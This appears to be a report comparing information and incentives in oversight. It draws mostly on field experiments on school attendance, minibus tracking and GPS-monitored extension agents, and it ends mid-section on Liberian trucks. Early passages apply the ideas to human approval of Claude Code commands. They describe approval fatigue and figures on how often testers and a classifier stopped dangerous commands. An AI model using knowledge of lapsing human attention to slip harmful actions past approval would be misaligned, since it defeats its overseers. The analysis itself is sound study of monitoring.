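# Information versus incentives in the oversight of deployed AI systems

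## What information and incentives can each do for an overseer

Oversight of a deployed AI system means that a person or organisation watches what the system does in use and steps in when something goes wrong. Economists have run field experiments on how to improve people's oversight of other people, including parents monitoring truant children, managers monitoring drivers, and regulators monitoring factories. Two kinds of help recur in this work: giving the overseer a better record of what happened, and attaching money or a penalty to the result. Which of them improves monitoring more, and at what cost, is a long-standing question about people that has only fairly recently been asked about AI.

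In this report, the overseer is the person or body whose job is to notice and correct what goes wrong. The monitored party is the person, firm or AI system whose actions the overseer monitors. Overseers seldom see those actions directly, so they usually rely on a record made by a reporter, which can be a person or a system. For example, when a parent wants to know whether a child went to school, the parent is the overseer, the child is the monitored party, and the teacher who marks the register is the reporter.

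One AI example is Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the default in March 2026, when every file change and shell command required the user's approval. Here the user is the overseer, the agent is the monitored party, and the reporter is the part of the program that displays the proposed command. Anthropic has since moved away from this arrangement, and Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reported that several paid plans would default to a mode with far fewer prompts from 14 August. Manual approval is still the simplest example of a person overseeing an agent one action at a time.

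An information treatment gives the overseer a better record without changing anyone's pay or penalties for the monitored result. One example is a text message to a parent on each day their child misses school. A conditional incentive is a payment or penalty that depends on a measured result, and it can go to the overseer, the monitored party or the reporter. A government can pay a mother if her child attends school, or it can pay the child. A regulator can pay an auditor more when a second inspection confirms the audit. Paying the auditor combines the two approaches to some extent, because the payment is a conditional incentive but it gives the overseer better information.

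### Deterrence and detection

Information and incentives can each help an overseer through deterrence or detection. Deterrence means that the monitored party behaves better because someone is watching, as when a child goes to school because a message about an absence would reach home before supper. Detection means that the overseer catches errors and corrects them, which works just as well if the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. For example, a user may read a proposed command, see that it would delete the wrong folder, and refuse it.

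What an overseer can do depends on when the information arrives. A parent who learns on Friday that their child missed school on Tuesday can only influence future attendance. An approval prompt appears before the AI system acts, so the user can still prevent the harm. An overseer who reads records afterwards is too late to prevent the action, but may be able to reverse some of the damage.

### The signal model

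The clearest account of how information and incentives interact is an economics paper, *The Schooling Decision* (Bursztyn and Coffman, 2012). It models deterrence in poor families in the towns around Brasilia, where many parents leave home early to work or look for work, and only 7% of the children in the sample said they travelled to school with a parent.

The monitored party chooses whether to take the desired action, which costs it c and brings it an expected gain of v. The interesting case is c > v, where the monitored party would not take the action if left alone. The overseer has an expected gain of V if the action is taken. The overseer cannot see whether it was taken, but receives a report that is correct with probability p, the signal accuracy, in either case. The report is uninformative at p = 0.5 and always correct at p = 1.

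Suppose the overseer promises a reward w whenever the report is favourable. A child who attends ends up with v − c + pw on average. A child who stays away still collects the reward whenever the report is wrong, and so expects (1 − p)w. Attending is the better choice if

v − c + pw ≥ (1 − p)w, which rearranges to w ≥ (c − v)/(2p − 1).

The overseer pays this reward only when the report is favourable, which happens with probability p if the child attends. The expected payment is therefore p(c − v)/(2p − 1), and overseeing is worthwhile only if V is at least that large. The following figures assume c − v = 10.

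| Signal accuracy p | Smallest reward that works | Expected bill, and so the lowest V at which overseeing pays | What the monitored party keeps beyond its net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A bad report is expensive because it also rewards the wrong behaviour. At p = 0.6, a party that shirks still collects the reward 40% of the time, so the reward has to be large enough that doing the action pays better than shirking. The last column shows what economists call an information rent, the surplus the monitored party receives because the overseer cannot observe its behaviour clearly. Better information moves money from the monitored party to the overseer, and it can also bring about an action that would not otherwise have happened.

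Going from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the threshold by 18.75, while going from 0.9 to perfection lowers it by only another 1.25.

Rearranging the same condition shows that the overseer's accuracy, p, must be at least V/(2V − (c − v)), or about 0.86 when V = 12. Below that, the overseer offers no reward and the child stays at home, even though both could be better off if the overseer could see clearly.

Either information or a payment can help this overseer, who starts from a report with p = 0.6. An information treatment that raises p to 0.9 is enough by itself, because the threshold falls to 11.25. Alternatively, an outside funder can pay the overseer T if the action happens. In Bursztyn and Coffman's version, the overseer keeps the transfer, so V + T replaces V, and T must be at least 18 to reach the threshold of 30. Information looks like the better option here if producing it costs less than the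 transfer.

For an overseer with V = 5, however, even a perfect report leaves the threshold at 10, so better information alone cannot make overseeing worthwhile. This overseer needs a payment of at least 5 with perfect information, or 6.25 at p = 0.9. In the model, information alone is enough when the overseer already values the result at more than the cost of compensating the monitored party, and poor visibility is the obstacle.

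Bursztyn and Coffman tested a consequence of this on families who were receiving R$120 a month (about US$60) on condition that a child aged 13 to 15 attended 85% of classes. They offered parents a choice between that payment and an unconditional one of the same size or larger, and put a randomly drawn choice into effect for 5% of participants. A parent who cares only about the money should take the larger sum. In the baseline group, 82% of parents turned down more money to keep the condition, giving up at least R$37 a month on average, over 6% of household income. Bursztyn and Coffman first offered other parents a free text message for every day their child missed school, and only about 20% of these parents would still pay to keep the condition.

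I think the drop is large enough to conclude that most of these parents had valued the condition for the information it gave them.

Under the model, the 20% should have been zero. Bursztyn and Coffman suggest that some parents may have doubted that the message service would work or that they would keep their phone number. FORRT's *The Schooling Decision*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that other researchers recomputed the drop of 58 percentage points from the original data. This check rules out an arithmetic error but doesn't show that parents elsewhere would make the same choice.

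Most of the children also preferred the conditional payment, although it obliged them to go to school. They had no money at stake in the question. The information rent could make this preference rational. A parent who starts to oversee also starts to give rewards, and when the report is imperfect, those rewards more than compensate the child for attending.

Bursztyn and Coffman studied what parents chose and did not measure whether attendance rose. They also never offered monitoring without a cash transfer, so their experiment does not show whether the messages alone would have got children into school.

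### What the model takes for granted

In the model, reading the report takes no effort. Claude Code's approval prompts show what can happen when it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. A test using commands known to be dangerous is stronger evidence, if it holds up. According to Hyrax, a developer blog relaying Anthropic's results at second hand, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The rate was roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. These results call for some caution because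 Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, but anyone who has clicked through a long series of warnings would expect attention to decline.

If reading each report lowers the overseer's payoff by r, the threshold for V rises by r. A more detailed record can then leave the overseer worse off. Moving from p = 0.9 to p = 1 saves the overseer 1.25, but that gain is lost if reading the perfect record lowers the payoff by 2 more. People seem to ration their attention in a roughly similar way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

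The overseer in the model also cares about the result and can act on the report. Most parents in Brasilia fitted this description: 93% said they rewarded attendance in some way, 36% with money. An official who gains nothing from a subordinate's good work has a V close to zero, and one who may not discipline anybody has no w to offer. Better records would not help either official. The overseer must also keep promises, because a parent gains by withholding the reward once the child has attended.

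A less obvious assumption of the model is that the overseer can't impose fines. The monitored party receives either a reward or nothing, which is reasonable for a child with no money. If the overseer could also fine a risk-neutral monitored party, the advantage of accuracy would largely vanish. At p = 0.6, a reward of 30 for a favourable report and a fine of 20 for an unfavourable one would make the action just worthwhile, at an expected cost to the overseer of 10, the same as with perfect information. However, 40% of those who did the right thing would pay the fine. Few people would accept such a scheme, and a court might not enforce it, so in practice heavy penalties tend to need accurate reports too.

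For AI systems, the larger difficulty is that the reward may have no counterpart. A user approving commands pays the agent nothing, and it is unclear what c and v would mean for a piece of software. The model fits better when the monitored party is a company that deploys an AI system or an employee who is supposed to check its output, because both can save costs and lose money. When the monitored party is the agent itself, an overseer has to rely mainly on detection during a session.

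A report with p = 0.9 deters almost as well as a perfect one, but when harmful actions are rare, most of the actions it flags are harmless. Suppose that ten actions in a thousand are harmful and that the report is right nine times in ten. It flags nine of the ten harmful actions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so an overseer who stops the agent at every flag is wrong eleven times out of twelve. Checking each flag first would avoid these mistakes, but the overseer would again have to spend time reading.

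### Why an incentive needs a measurement

Nobody can pay for a result without finding out whether it happened. The monthly R$120 payment in Brasilia relied on teachers who reported absences to principals, principals who passed the reports to the local government, and officials who made random visits to schools. Much of what an information treatment needs was therefore in place before any money was paid.

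A mother who receives the payment also learns that her child attended at least 85% of classes that month, and a mother who doesn't receive it has a reason to ask her child about attendance. In *Incentivizing School Attendance in the Presence of Parent-Child Information Frictions*, de Walque and Valente (2023) therefore separate two channels in a conditional payment, which they call incentivization and information. If researchers compare families who get such a payment with families who get nothing, they cannot tell how much of any improvement came from the money and how much from the information.

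A fair test of a payment compares information alone with the same information plus the payment. In Mozambique, de Walque and Valente did this by giving some parents a weekly attendance report and others the same report plus cash. Attendance has to be measured for both groups, so the further improvement from the payment has to justify only the payment's additional cost.

The model holds p fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a payment can make the record it depends on less accurate. When money depends on a report, the people who stand to gain have a reason to influence it. A family about to lose R$120, for example, may plead with the teacher, who may give way. To find out whether this has happened, someone has to check the result independently of the reporter, which adds to the cost of the incentive.

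## Attendance reports, cash and reminders for parents

In Mozambique, surveyors working for de Walque and Valente checked attendance independently by visiting schools unannounced and noting which girls were in class. The trial covered the last two grades of primary school in 173 schools in Manica, a province where girls' excess drop-out is above the national average. Only about 8% of young women in rural Mozambique have finished upper primary school by age 19, according to the International Growth Centre's *Incentivising school attendance in Mozambique*, a summary from one of the trial's funders.

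The researchers divided the schools at random into four groups. In 44 schools nothing changed. In 41, the class teacher kept an attendance card for every girl, with a circle for each day she came and a cross for each day she missed, so that parents who could not read could follow it. The girl took the card home at the end of each week and brought it back at the start of the next. Another 44 schools used the same cards, and the research team also paid the girl's parents 400 meticais (US$8.40) for each trimester in which her card showed at least 90% attendance. In the last 44, the girl herself received a voucher of the same value on the same condition, to spend on things such as a uniform, shoes or a school bag. Over a year the payments could reach eight times an agricultural labourer's daily wage.

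Parents already had some ways of checking on their daughters, but not very good ones. In 2014 focus groups, several better-educated parents said they looked through their daughters' notebooks. One girl said others spent the day in the street chatting to boys, then faked corrections in their notebooks to show at home. One parent who could not read listened to what their daughter told her brothers. More than 80% of parents thought a weekly attendance card would be useful.

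These parents were probably also too optimistic. In October 2015, before the trial, parents in the control schools reported that their daughters had missed an average of 1.1 days that month. In the following year's spot checks, about 35% of the girls on the class roll were absent, which would be seven days in a month of twenty school days. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the roll may include girls who had left during the year and the surveyors counted anyone out of the room as absent, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

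### How much the cash added

Attendance in the control schools averaged 65%. The table shows how much higher it was in the other groups, first with every school counting equally and then with larger schools counting for more. The last column gives the gain on a short maths test.

| What the school introduced | Attendance, schools equal (points) | Attendance, larger schools count more (points) | Maths score, from 0 to 4 |
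|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | +4.5 | +4.2 | +0.18 |
| Cards and cash for parents | +6.0 | +5.1 | +0.02 |
| Cards and vouchers for girls | +8.3 | +6.0 | +0.20 |

The figures in the first column come from the 2018 working paper and are consistent with the 2023 journal version. In the journal version's appendix, de Walque and Valente re-estimate the effects after dropping the largest and smallest schools, dropping periods when armed conflict closed many schools, and adjusting for differences between the groups before the trial. When each school is weighted equally, the effect of the cards ranges from 3.8 to 5.0 points, that of cards and cash from 5.5 to 6.9, and that of cards and vouchers from 7.2 to 8.6.

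Before the trial, parents reported 0.76 missed days a month in the cash schools and 0.66 in the voucher schools, compared with 1.1 in the control schools. If those reports were right, attendance was already better in the cash and voucher schools, and a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the payments. Adjusting for this earlier difference lowers the effect of cash to 5.6 points and that of vouchers to 7.8. However, the adjustment relies on what parents believed before they had seen any cards, so it may not remove the whole difference.

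De Walque and Valente summarize the trial by saying that the cards had 75% of the effect of cash (4.5 points divided by 6.0). The trial cannot establish that cash adds little to the cards, because both estimates are uncertain and the gap between them is more uncertain still. If cash added nothing, a gap of at least 1.5 points would still appear by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). Working back from that p-value, the data are compatible with anything from cash lowering attendance by about 3 points to cash raising it by about 6, on top of the effect of the cards. An increase of 6 points would more than double the effect of the cards alone.

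The trial's main limitation is its small number of schools. With 44 schools in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was 7.8 points or more. It would probably have missed a difference of two or three points, which would matter a great deal to a ministry choosing between the two policies.

The effect of the cards alone is also less certain than the effect of cards with cash. The p-value is 0.055 for the cards alone and 0.01 for the cards with cash, and the plausible range for the cards alone runs from roughly zero to 9 points. The cards seem more likely than not to have worked, especially since trials elsewhere found gains from similar reports, but the estimate is too imprecise to support a figure as exact as 75%.

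Giving larger schools more weight also changes the comparison. The result is then closer to the effect on the average girl than to the effect on the average school, and that is probably what a ministry would want to know. The vouchers' estimated effect falls the most, from 8.3 points to 6.0, so they seem to have worked better in smaller schools. The cards' effect goes from 54% to 70% of the vouchers' effect, and from 75% to 81% of the cash effect.

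The weighting of schools matters for the trial's claim that vouchers for girls clearly beat cards alone. When all schools count equally, the p-value for that difference is 0.09, which is suggestive. It rises to 0.35 when larger schools count for more. A few tiny schools can't explain the high estimate, because it stays above 8 points without the smallest 5% and the largest 5% of schools. Still, a reader who cares about the number of girls in class has little reason to be confident that vouchers did better.

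Paying the girl makes good sense in theory because she knows whether she went to school, so the payment doesn't depend on her parents finding out and then enforcing attendance. Several parents in the focus groups said they wanted a daughter to attend but she wouldn't, so a better record might not have helped them much. Some of the vouchers' effect may also have come from the uniforms and shoes they paid for, since parents and girls both named a lack of soap and decent clothes among the main causes of absence. However, parents in the cash schools could buy the same goods with their money.

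### What the payments cost

The International Growth Centre describes the cards as cheap and easy to extend to more schools, but doesn't say how much they cost. A girl who met the 90% condition in all three trimesters would earn US$25.20 in a year, so the transfers could cost at most US$2,520 a year for every hundred girls.

On an average day, cash brought 1.5 more of those hundred girls to class than cards alone did. The payments would come to US$1,680 for each extra girl attending for a year if every girl qualified every time, or US$840 if half the payments fell due. For vouchers, the figures are about US$660 and US$330, or roughly double that when larger schools are given more weight. The vouchers would probably cost the organisers less than face value, because they can buy uniforms and bags in bulk, unless transport costs cancelled out the saving.

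These figures depend on the attendance estimates behind them. If cash really added 6 points, the highest figure would fall from US$1,680 to about US$420. If cash added nothing, no amount of it would produce an extra day of attendance. The figures also leave out administrative costs and treat the whole transfer as a cost of raising attendance, though a government that wants to help poor families anyway would count some of it as a benefit.

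### A clearer answer on cash from Bangladesh

A trial in northern Bangladesh found a much larger gap between the effects of information and cash. *School Attendance Information or Conditional Cash Transfer?* (Fujii, Ho and colleagues, 2023) followed about 800 pupils in grades 6 to 9 at three schools over two years. One group of parents received a weekly text and voice message about their child's attendance. Two other groups received the same messages and a payment for each day the child attended, and a control group received nothing.

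The control group attended 57% of the time. Messages raised attendance by 5.4 percentage points, and messages with cash raised it by 12.4. Information therefore accounts for about two fifths of the combined effect, and cash for the rest.

The gap is wider for regular attendance. Only 13.4% of the control group reached 80% attendance, a common target in such programmes. Messages alone raised that share by 7.1 percentage points. Messages with cash raised it by 24.4 points when parents earned the money by sending the child, and by 28.6 points when they stood to lose the same money if the child stayed away. Fujii and colleagues could not distinguish the two cash effects statistically.

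Cash seemed to do more here than in Mozambique, perhaps partly because the pupils were older. Many could have been earning wages, and girls could have been facing pressure to marry. In the signal model, a higher cost of attending means that even a parent with perfect information about attendance might not find it worth insisting. The form of the payment probably matters too. A Bangladeshi family earned something for every day attended, whereas a Mozambican family needed 90% attendance over a whole trimester. With average attendance at 65%, many girls in Mozambique may have been too far below the threshold for the money to make a difference, and a girl who missed too many days early in the trimester could no longer earn the payment.

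When payment is by the day, most of the money goes on days when the child would have come anyway. Attendance in the groups with cash was about 69%, and cash accounted for 7 percentage points of that, so a funder pays for roughly ten days of attendance to get one more than the messages alone would produce. Fujii and colleagues estimate that the most cost-effective payment would be 24 to 27 taka a day (22 to 25 US cents), about 30% of what a child could earn by working.

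The advantage of cash also faded. In the year after the programme, girls in the groups that had received messages, with or without cash, still attended more than girls in the control group, and the two effects had converged. Parents may have kept up the habit of checking after the payments ended, though it is hard to be sure from one follow-up at three schools.

### Maths scores

In Mozambique, surveyors also tested the girls in maths, and cash for parents improved scores the least. The test was scored from 0 (could not recognise single digits) to 4 (could do division with remainders), and girls in control schools averaged 2.16. The average was 0.18 higher in schools with cards and 0.20 higher in those with cards and vouchers, but only 0.02 higher in those with cards and cash for parents.

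Both gains are a little under a fifth of the standard deviation of girls' scores, which is large compared with four or eight more days of school in every hundred. If the estimates are right, parents who saw the cards probably did more than send their daughters to class. They may, for example, have asked about lessons or made time for homework.

The averages don't show a difference between stronger and weaker pupils. About 11% of girls got the top score, and that share rose by 7 percentage points with cards alone and by nearly 5 with cards and cash. But the share of girls who could not recognise two-digit numbers was also 3 points higher with cash than in the control schools, though that difference could easily be chance. The two changes with cash roughly cancel out in the average.

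The International Growth Centre suggests that cash for parents may have counterproductive effects on learning. A parent who earns money for attendance may make sure the girl is in class and do nothing more to help her learn. But the attendance condition alone can't explain the results, because the girls with vouchers faced the same condition and their scores went up. The trial has no direct evidence on why rewarding the parent would reduce a girl's interest in schoolwork but rewarding the girl would not.

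All the maths results call for some caution. De Walque and Valente registered the test as a secondary outcome, and their trial could reliably detect only a change of 0.34 points or more, nearly twice what it found. When small trials find an effect, they tend to overestimate it. The difference in maths scores between cards alone and cards with cash has a p-value of 0.08, or 0.03 after adjusting for earlier differences between schools, so it is only somewhat better supported than the difference in attendance. In Bangladesh, neither messages nor cash changed maths scores.

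### Whether the parents knew more

If the cards worked by informing parents, parents should have ended up better informed. Asking parents directly did little to test this, because the parents of 89% of girls in the control schools said they already kept a close eye on attendance. That left almost no room for improvement, and none of the three interventions detectably changed the figure.

A better test in the working paper compares the absences parents reported with those surveyors found in spot checks. An informed parent should report more missed days when the girl misses more school. In the schools with cards, parents' reports predicted the spot-check results, most strongly where the parents stood to earn cash. In their 2023 abstract, de Walque and Valente accordingly conclude that information alone improves parents' monitoring.

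The stronger link in the cash schools makes it a little harder to separate information from incentives. Every school with cards used the same cards, so the parents with cash should have known no more than the others. Perhaps they read the card more carefully because money depended on it, or learned from a missing payment something they had overlooked. Teachers may also have taken more care over the card when a family's payment depended on it. In any of these cases, cash would have worked partly by improving information, so the extra 1.5 points of attendance can't be attributed to the incentive alone.

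The reports also depended on an incentive, because teachers received mobile phone credit for handing in complete cards. So even in the schools without cash or vouchers, teachers were paid to report. A government that copied the system but left out the phone credit might get many blank cards.

A complete card could still be inaccurate. A teacher could earn the airtime by drawing circles all week regardless of attendance, and in the schools with payments, families had a reason to encourage this. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the research team checked the cards during one to three unannounced visits per trimester. The visits probably limited cheating, but they also cost money, and anyone running the programme on a small budget might be tempted to drop them. False circles could not have inflated the measured gains in attendance,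 because those came from the surveyors' own counts.

The parents with cards knew more and their daughters came to school more, but this doesn't show that the knowledge caused the attendance. Fujii and colleagues point out that a girl might come to school just to collect her card, whatever her parents do with it. Their own messages went straight to parents' phones and raised attendance by about the same amount, which makes that explanation less likely. However, their design doesn't rule out the possibility that the weekly messages worked by reminding parents about school rather than by informing them.

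### Reminders with no information in them

Some parents fail to oversee a child's attendance because they hold a false belief, for instance that the child goes to school every day. Others could find out but have other things on their minds. An accurate report helps both, because it corrects the false belief and prompts parents to think about attendance. A plain reminder can only prompt them. To find out which effect matters, researchers need a group that gets the reminder without the facts, and the trials in Mozambique and Bangladesh had no such group.

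*When the Effects of Informational Interventions Are Driven by Salience* (Lichand, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 19,300 ninth-grade students in 287 public schools in São Paulo. Teachers recorded each week whether students came to maths classes, arrived on time and did their homework. Some parents then received texts with facts about their own child, such as how many maths classes the child had missed in the last three weeks. Others received texts that named the child and stressed the importance of attending every class, but gave no facts about what the child had done. A control group received no texts.

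Many parents had false beliefs about their child's attendance that information could correct. The researchers' account of the experiment, *Reminders to parents can improve student outcomes* (VoxDev, 2026), reports that only about a third of parents could say correctly how often their child had missed class. More than 40% thought their child had missed no classes in three weeks, but this was true of only about 15%.

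The texts with facts raised attendance by about 2 percentage points and test scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, and cut the share of students repeating the year by about a third. The effects of the plain reminders were 89% to 126% as large, depending on the outcome. Like the 75% in Mozambique, these are ratios of uncertain estimates, so they don't prove that the two kinds of text are equally good. But the reminders did about as well on several outcomes, in a much larger group of children than in Mozambique, and a big advantage for the facts would probably have shown up.

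Parents who got facts became much more accurate about their child's attendance, while those who got reminders became no more accurate. Yet both groups said they asked about school more often, encouraged their children to study more and talked more about grades and classes. Under the signal model, a message should have no effect if it leaves the parent's view of attendance as imprecise as before. But the model assumes that parents are already paying attention, and many of these parents apparently weren't.

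The parents who got reminders may still have learned something. *Are the Effects of Informational Interventions Driven by Salience?* (Bettinger, Cunha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that parents in both groups became more accurate about whether their child's grades were rising or falling, though not about how high the grades were. Neither kind of text contained this information, so the most likely explanation is that the texts prompted parents to ask their child or look at a school report. If so, attention and information are less separate than they first appear, because attentive parents gather information themselves.

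The reminders may also have changed the children's behaviour directly. A student who hears that the school has been texting home about maths may assume that it is reporting absences too, and may behave better even if the parents do little. The parents' accounts suggest that this was not the only effect, but after months of texts about school, parents may have given the answers they thought a good parent should give.

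Two other findings fit the idea that the texts worked by drawing attention. In a separate experiment, parents who got more frequent reminders, none with facts about their child, saw larger benefits. And messages about maths mostly improved maths, while more general messages helped across subjects. The effect of frequency matters in practice because a school can send reminders at any time, but can send new facts only as often as teachers record them. Adding more reminders presumably stops helping at some point, though a weekly text is far less frequent than the dozens of approval prompts that tire users of Claude Code.

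VoxDev cautions that every reminder draws attention away from something else. If parents give maths homework attention that would have gone to something more valuable, the family could end up worse off even though test scores improved. An accurate report is easier to defend because a parent who learns that nothing is wrong can return to other concerns, whereas a weekly reminder never provides that reassurance.

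### When the facts added something

An older experiment in Philadelphia had a different result. In *Reducing Student Absences at Scale by Targeting Parents' Misbeliefs*, Rogers and Feller (2018) sent letters over a school year to the parents of students at high risk of missing a lot of school. Some letters only stressed the importance of attendance. Others also stated how many days the student had missed so far, and a third group compared that number with a typical classmate's.

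The plain reminder reduced absences, which is evidence that drawing parents' attention to attendance helped here too. Adding the student's own total roughly doubled the effect, so the correct number changed what these parents did beyond getting them to think about attendance. Adding a comparison with classmates made no further difference that Rogers and Feller could detect. Parents were apparently less interested in how their child compared with others than in how much school their child had missed.

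The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why facts mattered in Philadelphia and not in São Paulo, but one difference that looks important is how often parents heard from the school. The Philadelphia letters arrived only a handful of times a year, so each one did less to keep school on a parent's mind, and its effect depended more on what it said. Parents in São Paulo heard from the school often enough that the prompt alone may have produced most of the improvement that messages could bring.

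The choice of students probably mattered as well. Rogers and Feller picked children who were likely to be absent a lot, so an accurate total would often have been bad news for their parents. The São Paulo experiment covered ordinary ninth-grade classes, where some parents would have learned that their child was missing more school than they thought, and others that they had little to worry about. A reassuring text gives a parent no reason to act, whereas a reminder puts the same mild pressure on everybody.

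Parents can also work out some facts more easily than others. They can easily ask a child about yesterday's maths class, but few keep a running count of absences from September onwards, and days off that each seemed reasonable at the time can add up to several weeks. A reminder is unlikely to lead parents to the total, because they would have to reconstruct months of attendance and the child has little incentive to help.

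The Mozambican trial doesn't clearly support either explanation. Its cards arrived every week, which favours the attention explanation, but the parents seem to have been badly wrong about how often their daughters were in class, and some could not read the notebooks that might have corrected them. A reminder would have prompted such parents to check without giving them a reliable way to do it. For a mother whose daughter fakes corrections in her notebook, the teacher's circles and crosses are probably much more useful than a text about the importance of school.

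## Tracking data for managers of drivers and field workers

Employers whose staff work out of sight have much the same problem as the mother whose daughter fakes corrections in her notebook, but they can usually do more about it, such as changing a worker's terms, giving new orders or hiring someone else. They also lose money when the work goes badly, so they have a reason to act on what they learn.

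In Nairobi, a minibus owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target of about US$31, which the driver has to hand over in the evening. The driver keeps any fares above the target and the owner pays for repairs, so a driver stuck in traffic can save time by taking a rough side road without paying for a broken axle. Owners try to monitor drivers by phoning them, visiting the terminus and posting people along the route to see whether the bus goes past.

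In *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021) fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave 126 randomly chosen owners access to the data for six months. A phone app showed these owners the bus's location, route, distance travelled and engine running time. It also listed alerts for speeding, sharp braking and similar events. The app could not show fares because the tracker didn't count passengers.

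Drivers in both groups knew about the tracker, but the researchers didn't tell them whether the owner could see the data. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what the owners did with the data, which makes this an unusually clean test of the effect of giving owners information.

### What changed on the minibuses

About 70% of the owners looked at the app every week, and half looked every day. They knew more than other owners about mileage and trips off the licensed route, and they spent less time checking up on drivers.

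By the sixth month, their minibuses were running almost an hour and a half longer per day, a 10% increase on a working day of about 14 hours. The drivers also stayed closer to their licensed routes, and daily repair costs were about US$2, or 46%, lower. Fares stayed roughly the same. Owners' profits rose by about 12%, or US$4.40 a day, in the fourth and fifth months. The tracker cost US$125.

It is less clear how much the owners changed the drivers' contracts. In theory, an owner who wants gentler driving should lower the target, because staying off the side roads loses the driver some fares. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2019), reports a reduction of about 4% by the last month. The 2021 version describes the reduction as not statistically significant. The journal version, *Monitoring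 in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), still says in its abstract that owners changed the terms to get more effort and less risk. Much of the change may have been unwritten, since an owner with the app could tell a driver to stay on the route and then see whether he did.

The trackers recorded hours and routes, but the owners reported repair costs and profits themselves each day. The largest effects also come from a month-by-month analysis, whereas the researchers had planned to pool all six months. It makes sense that the effects grew, since owners took a few months to get used to the app, but the month-six figures probably overstate the effects in an average month.

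The extra profit, averaged over the study, comes to about US$1,200 a year, so two months of data should be worth US$200 to an owner. When the researchers offered two more months at the end of the study, owners were willing to pay about US$45 on average. They may have been short of cash, or they may not have credited the tracker with the higher profits. The profit estimate may also be too high.

Part of the owners' gain seems to have come at the drivers' expense. Kelley and colleagues estimate that the job became worth US$31 less to the average driver, a loss of 7%, while the owner gained US$41. In terms of the signal model, information rent moved from drivers to owners. The exact split is uncertain because the estimate depends on assumptions about how much drivers dislike longer hours and careful driving.

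Even so, in a survey six months after the experiment, 65% of drivers said the tracker had made their job easier. Schönholzer told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that conscientious drivers often struggle to convince sceptical owners that they have done what they were supposed to do. Tracking data can help them prove, for example, that they were stuck in traffic all afternoon.

### The safety alerts

Owners had as much access to the safety alerts as to the mileage, but the 2019 version of the study found that the alerts had no detectable effect on speeding or the number of unsafe events. Owners pay for a broken axle, but passengers and pedestrians bear most of the danger from a speeding bus. In the signal model's terms, the owners' V was high for careful treatment of the vehicle but apparently low for careful treatment of the passengers, and a better record couldn't make up for that.

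Four months into the experiment, the researchers began paying half the drivers in each group for safe driving. They used the same trackers to compare each day's driving with the driver's own earlier record, and paid more for fewer violations. *Safer Driving for a Price* (Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, 2026), a later analysis of 203 minibuses, reports that speeding fell by 29% and harsh braking by 13%. Drivers did not simply move their unsafe driving to other times or places. However, the improvement faded quickly, and the 2019 version had already found that it did not outlast the payments.

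The payments worked because they didn't depend on the owner caring about safety. The researchers in effect took over oversight of this one result, and a city government could do the same if it had the money and access to the data.

A pilot in Addis Ababa provides weak evidence in the other direction. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) offered minibus drivers a weekly bonus of 1,000 birr and deducted 100 birr for each speeding or braking violation. They found no real effect on safety, as they report in *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety*. But the pilot had only 50 drivers, and about a third of them were not assigned to their group at random, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in Nairobi.

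### Choosing whom to track in Paraguay

Unlike a minibus owner with one driver, a manager with several workers has to decide whom to monitor. The government of Paraguay faced this decision in 2014, when it began giving GPS phones to its agricultural extension agents. These agents visit farms to advise on crops, prices and marketing, and each serves about 80 farmers. The phones let supervisors see where an agent was and how long he or she stayed there.

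Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, found that the phones raised the share of farmers visited in the previous week by 6 percentage points, or 22%. These figures imply that agents without the phones visited about 27% of their farmers in a week. The visits did not get shorter, and farmers were somewhat more satisfied.

Performance pay can't explain the increase, because the agents had none. Supervisors could still reprimand agents who stayed at home, unlike in cases where no one acts on the records. The phones also had other uses, such as sending a specialist a photograph of a diseased crop, which may have made farm visits more worthwhile. Monitoring therefore may not have produced the whole gain.

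Before handing out the phones, the researchers asked supervisors which agents should get them, but then assigned the phones at random so they could measure the effect separately for agents the supervisors had picked and agents they had passed over. Among the agents the supervisors had picked, a phone raised the chance that a farmer had been visited in the past week by 15.4 percentage points. Among the others, it lowered the chance by 3.6 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

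The supervisors evidently knew something useful about their staff. Their choices had little to do with an agent's sex, cognitive ability or personality type, so the ministry could not have made the same choices from personnel files. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that giving phones to the 75% of agents whom supervisors would choose first would raise visits by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for a random 75% and about 6 points for all agents.

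The ministry could also allocate phones without asking the supervisors, but it would first need an experiment to help predict which kinds of agents respond to monitoring. By using those predictions to give phones to 70% of agents, it could raise visits by an estimated 9 points. These are projections from a statistical model, and no one has tried either method of allocation in practice.

Dal Bó and colleagues allow that some agents may work less when monitored because they resent it. The 3.6-point fall is weak evidence for this by itself, but managers in Liberia behaved as if they worried about something similar.

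### Why a manager might turn down a free tracker

In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau (2017) ran an experiment with 150 trucks in Liberia. She offered managers a free GPS tracker, with installation and instructions, for randomly chosen trucks. Liberian roads are often unpaved and turn to mud in the rain, so a manager can't easily tell whether a late driver got stuck or took a long break. Managers declined the tracker for 35% of the trucks, even though it should have been very useful to them.

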